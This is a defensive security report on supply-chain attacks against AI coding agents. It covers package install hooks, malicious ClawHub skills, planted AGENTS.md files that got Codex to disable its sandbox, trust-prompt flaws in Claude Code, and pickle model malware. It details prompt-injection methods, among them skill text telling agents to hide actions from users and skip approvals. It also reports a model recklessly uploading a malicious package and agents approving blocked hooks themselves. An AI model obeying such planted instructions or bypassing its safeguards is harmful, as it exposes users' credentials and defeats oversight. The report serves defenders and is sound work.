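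A cooldown, which is a wait before installing new releases, works best against hijacked versions of popular packages, which many companies scan within hours. It does little against an obscure package that nobody examines. Security companies scan new releases without waiting for victims, so they would probably still find malware that a scanner can recognise even if everyone used a cooldown. Universal waiting could make it harder to discover code that starts only in a particular situation.

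Since version 11, released in April 2026, pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default. npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, but users have to switch it on. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, now has a built-in cooldown too, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). Since 22 July, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen account could have added a malicious file to an old release, and a cooldown based only on the release's age would not have blocked it.

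### The delay to security fixes

A wait also delays fixes. If a library's developers fix a serious flaw on Monday morning, a team with a 7-day wait stays vulnerable until the next Monday. Package managers let users exclude packages from the wait, but Robert notes that this removes the protection where it was needed. An attacker who takes over an excluded package can reach the team immediately.

Which risk is greater depends on the flaw. If attackers are already exploiting it on servers like the team's, a week is too long to wait. Most flaws are less urgent, and many are in functions the project never calls. For routine updates by agents, a 7-day wait seems a sensible default, because 24 hours may be too short even when researchers find the malware the same morning.

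For urgent fixes, a person should exempt one exact version from the wait, not the whole package, after confirming the flaw in a security advisory from outside the package. The agent should not decide this alone, because an attacker can easily write "critical security fix" in the release notes of a malicious version. An agent allowed to skip the wait for security reasons could then install that version immediately.

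### When the agent can approve its own hooks

npm 12 assumes that a person reads the warning about a blocked hook and decides. When an agent runs the installation, the warning goes to the agent, and it includes the command for approving the hook. The agent can run that command itself, or edit the allowScripts field directly, because the field is in an ordinary project file.

The agent will often have a legitimate reason to approve an install hook. Suppose a user asks it to fix a failing test that needs better-sqlite3. npm skips the hook that runs the native build, the installation succeeds, and the test then fails because a compiled file is missing. Approving the hook is the correct fix, but it would also look correct if the hook belonged to a malicious package disguised as one that needs compiling. How often agents approve hooks without reading the script is unknown, but a team can test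 its own agent with a harmless package whose hook only writes a file.

Asking the user each time may not help much, because Claude Code's users approve almost all permission prompts. Murata and Checkmarx both expect npm's warnings to cause the same fatigue. The strict setting is useful in a build system, where it stops any unapproved hook with an error. On a developer's machine it may backfire, because a failed installation gives the agent a stronger reason to approve the hook.

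An agent may also continue a task when it should stop. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued its task recklessly. Most coding agents never face such a task, but the case is a good reason not to give package-publishing tokens to agents that don't need them.

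A team has three places to put the approval outside the agent's control, and they protect different machines:

- In the harness, rules can block the approval command, the override option and edits to the allowScripts field. This stops an agent that takes the obvious route. An agent with a shell has many other ways to change a file, so the rules won't catch everything.
- In the repository, the team can require a named person to review every change to package.json. This protects colleagues and the build system. It comes too late for the machine where the agent works, because the hook runs there as soon as the agent approves it and repeats the installation.
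- In a separate installation service, a program under another account keeps its own list of approved hooks, installs the packages in a container without credentials and hands the finished folder to the agent. The agent can ask for an approval but cannot grant one.

The third option is the strongest and takes the most work. It does not protect against code that runs on import, because the agent's tests will run that code under the agent's own account unless the tests also run in a container without credentials.

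## Skills and instruction files that get an agent to run commands

Malware in a package needs a package manager or a program to start it. An attacker who writes a skill or an instruction file only needs an agent that follows the text, which happens in three steps:

1. The text enters the agent's context. An agent loads a skill when the task seems to call for it, and usually reads a project's AGENTS.md as soon as a session starts in that folder.
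2. The model treats the steps as part of the task. If a user asks for a summary of a video and the skill says that transcripts need a helper program, getting the helper looks like part of making the summary.
3. The model writes a shell command, and the harness runs it with the user's permissions.

The agent is meant to follow the file, and the shell is meant to run the command, so the attack involves no software flaw. A vulnerability scanner that compares version numbers therefore finds nothing, and there is no fixed version to install.

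Project documentation can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports tests in which malicious README instructions looked like ordinary setup steps, such as synchronising files. Agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

### ClawHavoc

Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills that ClawHub had in early 2026 and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign because they used nearly the same method, and named the campaign ClawHavoc.

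The attackers imitated tools that people want for their agents. They disguised about a third of the skills as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and 57 as YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program.

The skill's documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program as required. The instructions for Windows users were to download an archive from GitHub, unpack it with the password provided and run the program inside, which was a trojan that could record keystrokes. A password printed next to the download lets any reader open the archive but blocks automated scanners, so reviewers should treat one as a warning sign.

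Mac users were told to copy a script from a web page and paste it into Terminal. The script displayed a harmless-looking setup address while it decoded a hidden command. That command fetched a second script from the attackers' server, and the second script downloaded and started the malware.

Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals keychain passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions and files from the desktop. It also searches for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which fits the crypto-related bait.

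Of the other six malicious skills, two offered a working search of a prediction market, but each search also gave the attacker a remote command line on the user's machine. A weather skill sent the agent's settings file, where users keep keys, to a web address. The last three asked users to install a fake login tool. Koi counts these three separately from ClawHavoc, but their Mac instructions fetched malware from the same server, so the same people may have been behind both.

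By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills. ClawHub had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. The newer malicious skills included fake security scanners. Koi's tool for checking skills, Clawdex, is also a skill on ClawHub, so users looking for protection had to tell it apart from the fake scanners.

Koi's figures of 341 and 824 are counts of skills, many of which were near-copies under different names. They don't measure how many people installed the malware.

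### Fooling the user or directing the agent

The ClawHavoc attackers wrote instructions for people to follow. The agent might pass on the request to install something, but the user ran the installer. The command never went through the harness, so the harness could not prompt for permission or record what happened.

Other attackers write instructions for the agent and try to keep the user out of the process. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with instructions to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages without asking permission or mentioning the copy. Instructions in a skill for the messaging service Slack banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. An agent may follow such instructions even though they would probably make a person suspicious.

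| | Written for the user | Written for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the command | The user, in a terminal or by opening a download | The agent, through its harness |
| What can stop it | The user's suspicion, antivirus software, a ban on unapproved programs | The model's refusal, permission rules, a sandbox |
| Where to look afterwards | Shell history and browser downloads | The agent's session log |

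An agent with shell access can also carry out the instructions in a "Prerequisites" section that an attacker wrote for people. Investigators should therefore check both kinds of record after an incident.

Published figures don't always separate skills that trick people from skills that direct the agent. Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills in February and confirmed that 76 were malicious. It reports that 91% of these combined malicious code with prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates an AI model. But Snyk's scanner also labeled a fake ClawHub tool as prompt injection because its Mac prerequisites contained a hidden command, the same trick ClawHavoc used on people. The 91% therefore doesn't show how many attackers were trying to direct the agent.

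### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two directories that index skills stored on GitHub. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and had GPT-5.2 read the instructions as well. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate several times in a container with fake keys as bait, for at most 60 seconds a time, and recorded network connections and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
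3. Two researchers independently compared the behaviour of each of the 762 with its documentation. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were honest tools that do sensitive things, such as credential managers and security testing programs.

The directories removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

After remote scripts, the most common techniques were manipulating the agent's decisions (18.8% of all recorded instances) and harvesting credentials (17.7%). Of the 157 skills, 107 (68%) had code or instructions for accessing credentials, and 90 (57%) had code or instructions for sending data out.

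The 68% mostly reflects one publisher, which used a single template to make 85 of the skills, each imitating a different brand. The template included a promise that users' credentials would never leave their machine, but the skills installed a script from the attacker's server. At least 83 of these 85 skills harvested credentials, compared with at most 24 of the other 72, or about a third.

Most of the attackers ran code from elsewhere rather than trying to take control of the agent. In 110 skills, they used remote scripts without telling the agent to override its other instructions. In 16, they told the agent to override its other instructions but didn't use remote scripts, and in eight they did both. Even so, 84% of the malicious elements were in SKILL.md, so a reviewer who opened only the scripts would have missed most of them.

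The true number of malicious skills in the collection is probably higher. The researchers rechecked a sample of the candidates that had passed the container test and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93% of the sample contained code that starts only under conditions the test never met. Some of that code may be harmful, but it never ran during the test, so it is weak evidence either way.

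The 157 skills make up 0.16% of those in the two directories, far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub. ClawHub's share was higher partly because one campaign had flooded a small marketplace. Liu and colleagues also used a different method, counting only skills whose behaviour they had observed. They ran the skills in a container, with no user who might paste a command into Terminal, so their test may have missed some skills like ClawHavoc's.

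### Honest skills with exploitable flaws

An attacker can also exploit a flaw that a skill's author introduced by accident. In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues looked for such flaws in every skill on ClawHub.

One of their examples is a travel skill whose SKILL.md gives the agent a command with a blank for the destination. An attacker could send the user a travel request in which the city name contains a shell command. If the agent copies the name into the blank, the hidden command can run in two places. The agent's shell may run it while reading the command line, before the skill starts. If that shell doesn't run it, the skill may do so by passing the destination to a second shell without checking it.

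Another skill gave a language model excerpts from an e-book, had the model write a program to find the chapters, and then ran the program. An attacker could hide instructions in a book that tell the model to put malicious code in the program.

The team's automated tools flagged 848 skills for flaws of this kind in their own code. The researchers read every case by hand and confirmed 315. They also found 1,555 skills that depended on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78% of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill.

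Install instructions were a separate risk. The researchers estimate that about 910 SKILL.md files contained a risky one, such as an instruction to download a script and run it immediately. A simple text search had flagged 3,440 files. Most of those matches came from a pattern for exposed secrets, which also picked up security warnings and placeholder text.

In the test with a live agent, the planted payload ran in 97 of the 200 flagged skills, and in 95 of these it ran in the agent's own shell. To separate the two routes, the researchers reran the 97 cases twice. The payload ran in 92 cases with the ordinary shell, but in only 10 when the harness passed each part of the command directly to the program, with no shell to interpret it.

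The live agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In a smaller test, the larger gpt-4o refused values that were recognisably code but still passed on ones that looked like ordinary arguments. Newer models probably refuse more, so the 48.5% is a poor estimate for current agents. But a harness that lets a shell interpret untrusted text is still vulnerable, and any model that fails to detect the attack will trigger it.

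### Why counting vulnerabilities misjudges the risk

Such counts can greatly overstate the danger. Of the 1,555 skills with a vulnerable dependency, only 47 had a vulnerability that the agent's input could reach. Most of the others never imported the vulnerable package or never called the faulty function.

Of the 97 skills where the payload ran, 56 had no confirmed flaw in their own code. Even a perfect code review would have cleared them, and the attack would still have worked, because the weakness was in how the agent ran commands. Li and colleagues found that changing the harness stopped most of the successful attacks without changing any skill.

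Snyk reports that 36.8% of the skills it scanned had at least one security flaw, but that category ranges from malware to an API key left in a file by mistake. Snyk confirmed just under 2% of them as malicious. Readers of reports like this should ask whether anyone showed that an attacker's input could reach the flaws, and with which harness.

A team should therefore first stop its harness from passing skill arguments through a shell, if it can, and then fix the flaws in the code of the skills it uses. Alerts about vulnerable dependencies can usually wait, unless the skill calls the affected function.

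### The instruction file that targeted Codex

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the file meant to lure Codex. The company's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

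The file was about 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the attack was in one section near the end. There, the attacker asked Codex to do two things:

- Add a "project tools" server to its settings. Codex starts such servers when it launches, and the entry contained a command that installed function-color through macOS's job launcher, outside Codex's control.
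- Start a second Codex session with permission prompts and the sandbox switched off.

The settings apply to the whole machine, so later Codex sessions in other folders would run the command too. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Putting the request inside a long, dull document helped get Codex to comply.

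Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of Forever's tests. Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once in an isolated virtual machine. It is unclear what the package would have stolen from a Mac. The attacker used a macOS tool to install it, but David says the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows systems.

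Forever suggests that a website could have put the file in the folder, and has built a page that does this without a click. David adds that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. It is not known whether the real attacker used this route. NVIDIA has demonstrated another route, in which a malicious dependency plants instructions in the AGENTS.md that Codex reads.

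The victim also has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file only if it already trusts the folder from earlier work there. Forever says that about half of its customers run agents in Downloads. Those customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all users do it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Forever also sells monitoring for agents.

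The researchers wrote their own instruction file for Claude Code. It asked the agent to send its traffic through their server, which it described as a company gateway. Claude Code complied about half the time, which exposed the user's login token. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex, but the two attacks were different, so the rates can't be compared directly. Since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, so an attacker can now target both agents with one file.

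Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents did what they were built to do. Neither company had responded publicly by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. They could still make the attack harder, for instance by never trusting the Downloads folder.

Users can avoid this attack by starting agents only in project folders. Defenders can search machines for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files outside known projects and check the agents' settings for servers that nobody remembers adding.

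### What a permission prompt shows, and when there is none

A permission prompt typically shows the command or file change that the agent proposes, and lets the user allow it once, allow similar actions in future, or refuse. It usually doesn't show the source of the proposal, so a user who sees a request to install a package can't tell whether the agent chose the package for the task or followed an instruction in a stranger's file. If prompts named the file each command came from, users would notice an instruction from the Downloads folder much more easily.

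Several things can keep a prompt from appearing:

- The user started the session in a mode that bypasses prompts.
- The user has already allowed that kind of command. Someone who once gave an agent standing permission to install npm packages won't be asked about a malicious one.
- A second model reviews commands in the user's place.
- The command runs outside the harness, because the user pasted it into a terminal or because a changed setting starts it at the next launch.

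Once a user approves a single command, an attacker can use it to turn off all later approval prompts. The Codex file contained an instruction to start a new session without these prompts, and Liu and colleagues found three skills that misused Claude Code's option for skipping them. One of these skills, Plan Refine, also sent all requests for Claude models through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read the user's prompts and code. The options that turn off approval prompts in Codex and Claude Code both start with "dangerously", so a reviewer can search skills and session logs for that word.

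Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are harmless. But most of Anthropic's paid testers missed a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that many users don't read what they approve.

Forever measures how often an agent follows the instructions in an attacker's file. Claude Code normally requires the user's approval for the kind of settings change in Forever's file, so a careful user could have stopped some of the attempts that the model accepted. A real attack succeeds only if the model follows the instructions and the user either approves the change or never gets a prompt.

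If a second model reviews commands instead of the user, an attacker can try to influence that model too. PromptArmor used a single hidden line in a GitHub issue to get OpenAI's reviewing agent to approve a malicious npm installation. In Anthropic's own test, its reviewer did far better than people, so an automatic reviewer may still be the better choice for routine commands.

Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare. Fixed rules can reduce the number of requests a user has to read by blocking actions that an agent almost never needs, such as starting a session without prompts, changing its own settings, or downloading a script and running it immediately. These rules don't block commands that the user pastes into a terminal, so users should also know that a skill that requires this needs to be reviewed first.

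### A review procedure for skills

Scanners miss some malicious skills, so a person should review each one before an agent with real credentials uses it.

1. Read every linked file. Promptfoo describes attacks in which the harmful instruction is up to five links away from the starting document. The reviewer should read the raw text, because attackers sometimes hide instructions in comments or invisible characters that don't appear on the formatted page. If an agent helps, it should have no shell or network access, since reading the instructions is how the attack begins.

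The reviewer should look for extra programs to install, instructions to hide something from the user, changes to the agent's settings, and commands with blanks that the agent fills from emails or web pages. If the skill resembles a well-known one, comparing the two files is quicker than reading the whole skill. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a presentation skill in which the attacker had added three lines to almost 500. Those lines made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

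2. Pin the version. The team should install the exact commit it reviewed and review the changes before every update.

3. Run it in isolation. The test machine should contain fake credentials, and the reviewer should record which files the skill opens and where it connects. Liu and colleagues consider a comparison between documentation and behaviour the most effective check, because 73% of their malicious skills did something that their descriptions gave no hint of. Some attacks need longer than a minute or more than one session, so the reviewer should use the skill for several realistic tasks. If the documentation asks the user to install something, the reviewer has to do that on the test machine as well, or a skill like ClawHavoc's may look harmless.

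4. Forbid remote scripts. A pin covers only the files in the skill, so an attacker can still change anything that the skill downloads when it runs. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched and executed outside content at runtime, compared with 21% of the malicious ones. All code should therefore be in the reviewed folder. If a skill needs another program, the team can install it separately, with the checks it uses for packages.

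The ban on remote scripts causes little disruption. Li and colleagues confirmed that 445 of ClawHub's 48,682 skills, less than 1%, contain an instruction to download a script and run it directly. Many of these skills have honest authors, and a team that wants to use one can often save a reviewed copy of the script in the skill's folder and change the instruction to run that copy.

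## Repositories and model files that run code when opened

A developer who only wants to read a stranger's code often clones the repository and opens it in an editor, or starts an agent in it. Cloning normally runs nothing from the project, but opening the folder can run code if the project's settings contain a workspace hook. Loading a model file can also run an attacker's code, although many people think of models as plain data.

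### How a workspace hook starts

A settings file in a project's .claude folder can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs when a given event occurs. A hook for the SessionStart event runs whenever a session begins or resumes. Similarly, a VS Code task in the .vscode folder can be set to run when someone opens the project. Teams use both to set up development environments, so finding one in a repository isn't suspicious in itself.

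An attack through a workspace hook usually goes like this:

1. The user clones the repository and opens it in an editor or starts an agent there.
2. The tool asks whether the user trusts the folder, if it is set up to ask.
3. The user accepts.
4. The tool reads the project's settings and runs the command, often before the user has typed a request.
5. The command starts the payload with the user's permissions.

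An instruction file works only if the model cooperates, but a hook runs without the model. A filter on the model's traffic can't stop the hook, because the command may run before the agent has sent anything to the model (Fogel, *ChainDrop*, 2026). ChainDrop's hooks for Claude Code and VS Code each started a script in the other tool's folder. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), this made the connection easy to miss in a review.

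Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious npm packages added SessionStart hooks to the projects that installed them. The hooks ran each time someone reopened one of those projects in Claude Code, giving the attacker another chance to run code after installation.

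### What the tools ask before running project settings

Many of these questions also cover MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to give an agent extra tools, and a local MCP server is a program that the agent starts on the user's machine. A project's settings can specify such a program, so an attacker can use it much like a hook.

| Tool | When it asks | What the question shows |
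|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | When a session starts in a folder the user hasn't trusted | The permissions and extra folders that the project's settings would grant |
| Codex | Once for the project, then for each new or changed hook | The exact definition of each hook |
| Gemini CLI | For each new folder, but only if the user has switched this feature on | The project's commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings |
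| Cursor CLI (May 2026) | When the user opens a new folder | A warning about MCP servers, without a list |
| Copilot CLI (May 2026) | When the user opens a new folder | A general question about trust |
| VS Code | Once about the folder, and once about automatic tasks | Whether to trust the folder, then whether to allow the tasks |

VS Code keeps automatic tasks off by default and never runs them in an untrusted folder, according to WorkOS. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* recommends that users who are unsure about a folder leave it in Restricted Mode, which limits what code can run. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar safe mode in which Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to MCP servers. Gemini's question is the most informative in the table, but users have to turn it on first.

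In an interactive session, Claude Code runs no hooks, even the user's own, until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic's documentation mentions hooks and helper commands when describing the trust prompt for moving a running session to a new folder, but only permission rules and extra folders when describing the startup prompt. Users should therefore read the settings files themselves rather than rely on the prompt to show every command.

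When a user agrees to trust a folder, Claude Code saves that decision for the whole repository. If an attacker later takes over a colleague's account and adds a hook, the hook arrives in a folder the user already trusts. Codex handles this better because it stores a hash of each hook's definition and prompts the user again if the definition changes. But the hash doesn't cover the script the hook runs, so an attacker who can edit that script can do so without triggering a new prompt.

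Codex's extra check also applies only to hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex started an MCP server named in a project's settings as soon as the user trusted the project. In Claude Code, the researchers used the project's settings to change where the machine looked for programs, so when Claude Code automatically called Git at startup, it ran a program from the repository instead of the real Git. Neither test needed a response from the model or used a hook, so a reviewer who checks only for hooks would miss both.

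It is disputed how much Claude Code should tell users when it asks whether they trust a folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) showed that a repository could approve its own MCP servers, which Claude Code started once the user trusted the folder. An older prompt warned about these servers and offered to leave them off, but Claude Code 2.1 replaced it with a general question. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, on the grounds that a user who trusts a folder accepts its entire configuration. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, although some sessions skip it.

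Users can't make much of a decision if they don't know that a program is about to start. Anthropic is right that no list could cover everything a trusted project might run, but showing the commands that will run immediately would at least let users refuse an obviously strange one. The default answer also matters, because in all four command-line agents that Adversa AI tested, "yes" was already selected and users could accept by pressing Enter.

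### When nobody is there to answer

Developers also run agents from scripts and build systems, where nobody can answer a prompt about whether to trust the folder. In these sessions, Claude Code treats the folder as trusted, and according to Anthropic, hooks committed to the repository run even if the user has never trusted it.

Adversa AI tested this with Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's build service. The researchers put a malicious MCP server in a test repository and a made-up secret in the build's environment variables. Seconds after the workflow started, their collection server received all the variables, including the secret. If a project runs such a workflow on changes proposed by strangers, an attacker may only have to propose a change to steal the build's secrets.

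Gemini CLI instead stops with an error if the trust feature is on and nobody has trusted the folder. An operator can override this with an option or an environment variable, which makes running the project's settings a deliberate choice. However, a script copied from elsewhere may already include the override.

Claude Code has several options for running it unattended on an unfamiliar repository, and they block different things:

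- `--setting-sources user` makes it ignore the project's settings files and its list of MCP servers.
- `--bare` makes it ignore the project's hooks, skills, plugins and MCP servers. Environment values from the project's settings still apply, and Datadog Security Labs used such a value to replace Git.
- Turning off all hooks on the command line works for that run. Turning them off only in the user's own settings isn't enough, because the project's settings can turn them back on.

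Administrators can also allow only hooks that the organisation manages. None of these options makes the project's own tests safe to run, so the build should have no valuable credentials.

### Claude Code flaws that took effect before consent

The trust question protects users only if the tool waits for the answer. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways for a malicious project to act before Claude Code's users had answered, or to avoid the question altogether. Anthropic published these advisories:

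| Published | Advisory | What a malicious project could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Run commands after a warning that didn't make this clear |
| 3 October 2025 | CVE-2025-59536 | Start programs before the user answered |
| 19 November 2025 | CVE-2025-65099 | Run plugins for the package manager Yarn before the user answered |
| 21 January 2026 | CVE-2026-21852 | Receive the user's Anthropic API key before the user answered |
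| March 2026 | CVE-2026-33068 | Prevent the question from appearing |
| 24 April 2026 | CVE-2026-40068 | Pass itself off as a folder the user already trusted |

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three of these flaws, which the two researchers found for the security company Check Point. They reported the first on 21 July 2025. Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder and mentioned running files "with your permission". When the researchers accepted, a hook opened the calculator without asking again. The user had agreed to a warning that did not clearly describe hooks. Anthropic rewrote the warning in version 1.0.87, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025).

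Their second report, on 3 September, was more serious. The new warning covered MCP servers, but a project's own settings could approve those servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the trust question before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September by requiring the user's approval before the servers could run. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives the fixed version as 1.0.111 and listed no known exploitation on the day it appeared.

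The third flaw exposed the API key without running any of the project's code. Claude Code contacted Anthropic's servers before the user had answered whether they trusted the folder, and the project's settings could change the address it used. An attacker could therefore redirect these requests, which included the key, to their own server. With the key, the researchers could also read files that other developers had uploaded to the same shared workspace. They reported the flaw on 28 October, and by 28 December Anthropic had changed Claude Code to send no requests until the user trusts the folder.

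Other researchers found similar problems. GCVE's *GHSA-5hhx-v7f6-x7gv* (2025) covers the Yarn flaw. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code ran Git commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. Some Git settings name other programs for Git to run, so a malicious project could use them to start its own. Anthropic removed one of the Git commands in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found that another had the same weakness. Claude Code could also run a hook, or a script configured to supply the API key, before asking about trust. Version 2.0.71 fixed all of these by 16 December 2025.

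For the Git attacks, the attacker would normally have had to deliver the project some other way than cloning, for example as an archive, because Git doesn't copy a repository's local settings file when someone clones it. The flaws in Claude Code's own settings could be exploited through a clone, because those settings are ordinary project files that Git does copy.

In 2026, two flaws let malicious projects avoid Claude Code's trust question. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that versions before 2.1.53 read a project's preferred permission mode before showing the question, so a project could keep it from appearing by choosing the mode that skips permission prompts. In the April flaw, Claude Code relied on a Git file that records where a repository's main folder is, but didn't check the file's contents. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) explains that an attacker could point this file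 to a folder the victim already trusted, and the malicious project's hooks then ran immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the path of such a folder.

Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users probably received these fixes quickly. As with npm, old container images are a bigger concern, so teams should check the Claude Code version in each.

### Opening an unfamiliar repository

1. Read the settings before opening the folder. The repository's website shows them without running anything. Look in .claude, .codex, .gemini, .cursor, .vscode and .devcontainer, and at .mcp.json, for commands, environment values and automatic tasks, then read every script they name. This catches ordinary workspace hooks before they run. It can miss a command hidden in a less familiar setting.

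2. Open the project in a disposable virtual machine or container. It should have no credentials and no access to the user's home directory. This keeps a missed hook from reaching the user's keys.

3. Refuse trust while reading. Use VS Code's Restricted Mode, or switch on folder trust in Gemini CLI and choose not to trust the folder. This stops automatic tasks and project hooks when the tool works as intended. Accept only after reviewing the exact commit, and review the settings again after every update.

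4. Keep project settings and secrets out of unattended runs. Ignoring the project's settings stops hooks that would otherwise run without a question. Keeping deployment keys out of the build limits the damage if the agent runs malicious code some other way.

5. Inspect the files before moving them back to the main computer. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in a sandbox can change Git hooks and editor tasks, and that these changes appear on the user's computer immediately if the sandbox shares the folder. Checking the changes keeps a command planted inside the sandbox from running outside it.

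### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Many developers save a model's weights, which are large arrays of numbers, with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, Python follows them in order:

1. It reads simple values, such as names and numbers.
2. It looks up a function that the file names.
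3. It calls the function with values from the file.
4. It uses the result as part of the rebuilt object.

A pickle file can contain instructions to call Python functions, which lets pickle restore complicated objects, not just numbers. But ordinary pickle loading accepts almost any function Python can find, including functions that start other programs. An attacker can name one of those in the file, and it runs during loading, so checking the model afterwards is too late. Even if loading fails with an error, the harmful instruction may already have run.

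PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has traditionally used pickle inside its model files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its standard loading function accepts only a limited set of functions and object types by default. Older versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a vulnerability fixed in 2.6, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even with the option on. A program can still turn the restriction off, and other Python tools may load pickle files without it.

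### Why safetensors is safer, and what it leaves out

The safetensors format is designed to store only the arrays. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the weights doesn't run code chosen by the file's author. To run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the program that reads the format.

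Safetensors protects only the weights. A new kind of model may need Python code that the user's software doesn't include yet, so its developers put that code in the model's repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, can download and import the code, but only if the user allows it, usually with the `trust_remote_code` option. Importing the code runs it with the user's permissions, even if all the weights are in safetensors.

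The custom code may also come from a different repository than the weights. In that case, pinning the weights to a reviewed commit doesn't prevent the code from changing, so the user has to pin the code separately.

An agent may remove these protections to fix an error, just as it may approve a blocked npm hook. If a model needs custom code, Transformers stops with an error that includes the option that allows the code to run. PyTorch's error for a blocked pickle file includes a warning and instructions for loading the file without the restriction. As with packages, a team can have a program outside the agent's control download and check the models.

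### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

Reports of "malware on Hugging Face" cover attacks that work in very different ways:

| Case | What started the malware | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Two PyTorch models, reported in February 2025 | Loading the model file | A remote command line for the attacker |
| A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, reported in May 2026 | Running a script from the model's repository | A program that stole credentials and wallet data on Windows |
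| An Android campaign, reported in January 2026 | Installing an app that another app had downloaded | A remote-control program for phones |

ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained malicious instructions. Loading either one opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe, but the site removed them within a day of ReversingLabs reporting them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active campaign, so although the attack works, this case isn't evidence that it had many victims.

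The malware in the fake Privacy Filter was in a script separate from the model weights, so switching the weights to safetensors would have made no difference. The security company HiddenLayer found the attackers had copied the description of OpenAI's real model and told users to run a file that supposedly started it. On Windows, that file led to a program that stole browser data, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and briefly topped the site's trending list, but HiddenLayer suspected the attackers had inflated its popularity.

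In the Android campaign, the attackers used Hugging Face as free storage with a trusted name, and no AI models were involved. Bitdefender, another security company, found that they first persuaded people to install a fake security app. The app then asked for an update, and the download came from a Hugging Face dataset repository. Blocking pickle files would not have stopped this attack, which could have got past a company that allows every download from Hugging Face.

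### Loading an unfamiliar model

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Follow a link to the model from its developer's own website, and check the account name | Downloading a look-alike such as the fake Privacy Filter |
| Pin a reviewed commit and download only the files the model needs | Later changes to the model, and unnecessary scripts |
| Require safetensors, so that the loader can't fall back to a pickle file | Code that runs while the weights load |
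| Leave custom code off, or read every Python file and pin that code too | Code that runs when the library imports the model's files |
| Load the model for the first time in a container with no credentials or network access | Theft by code that the other steps missed |

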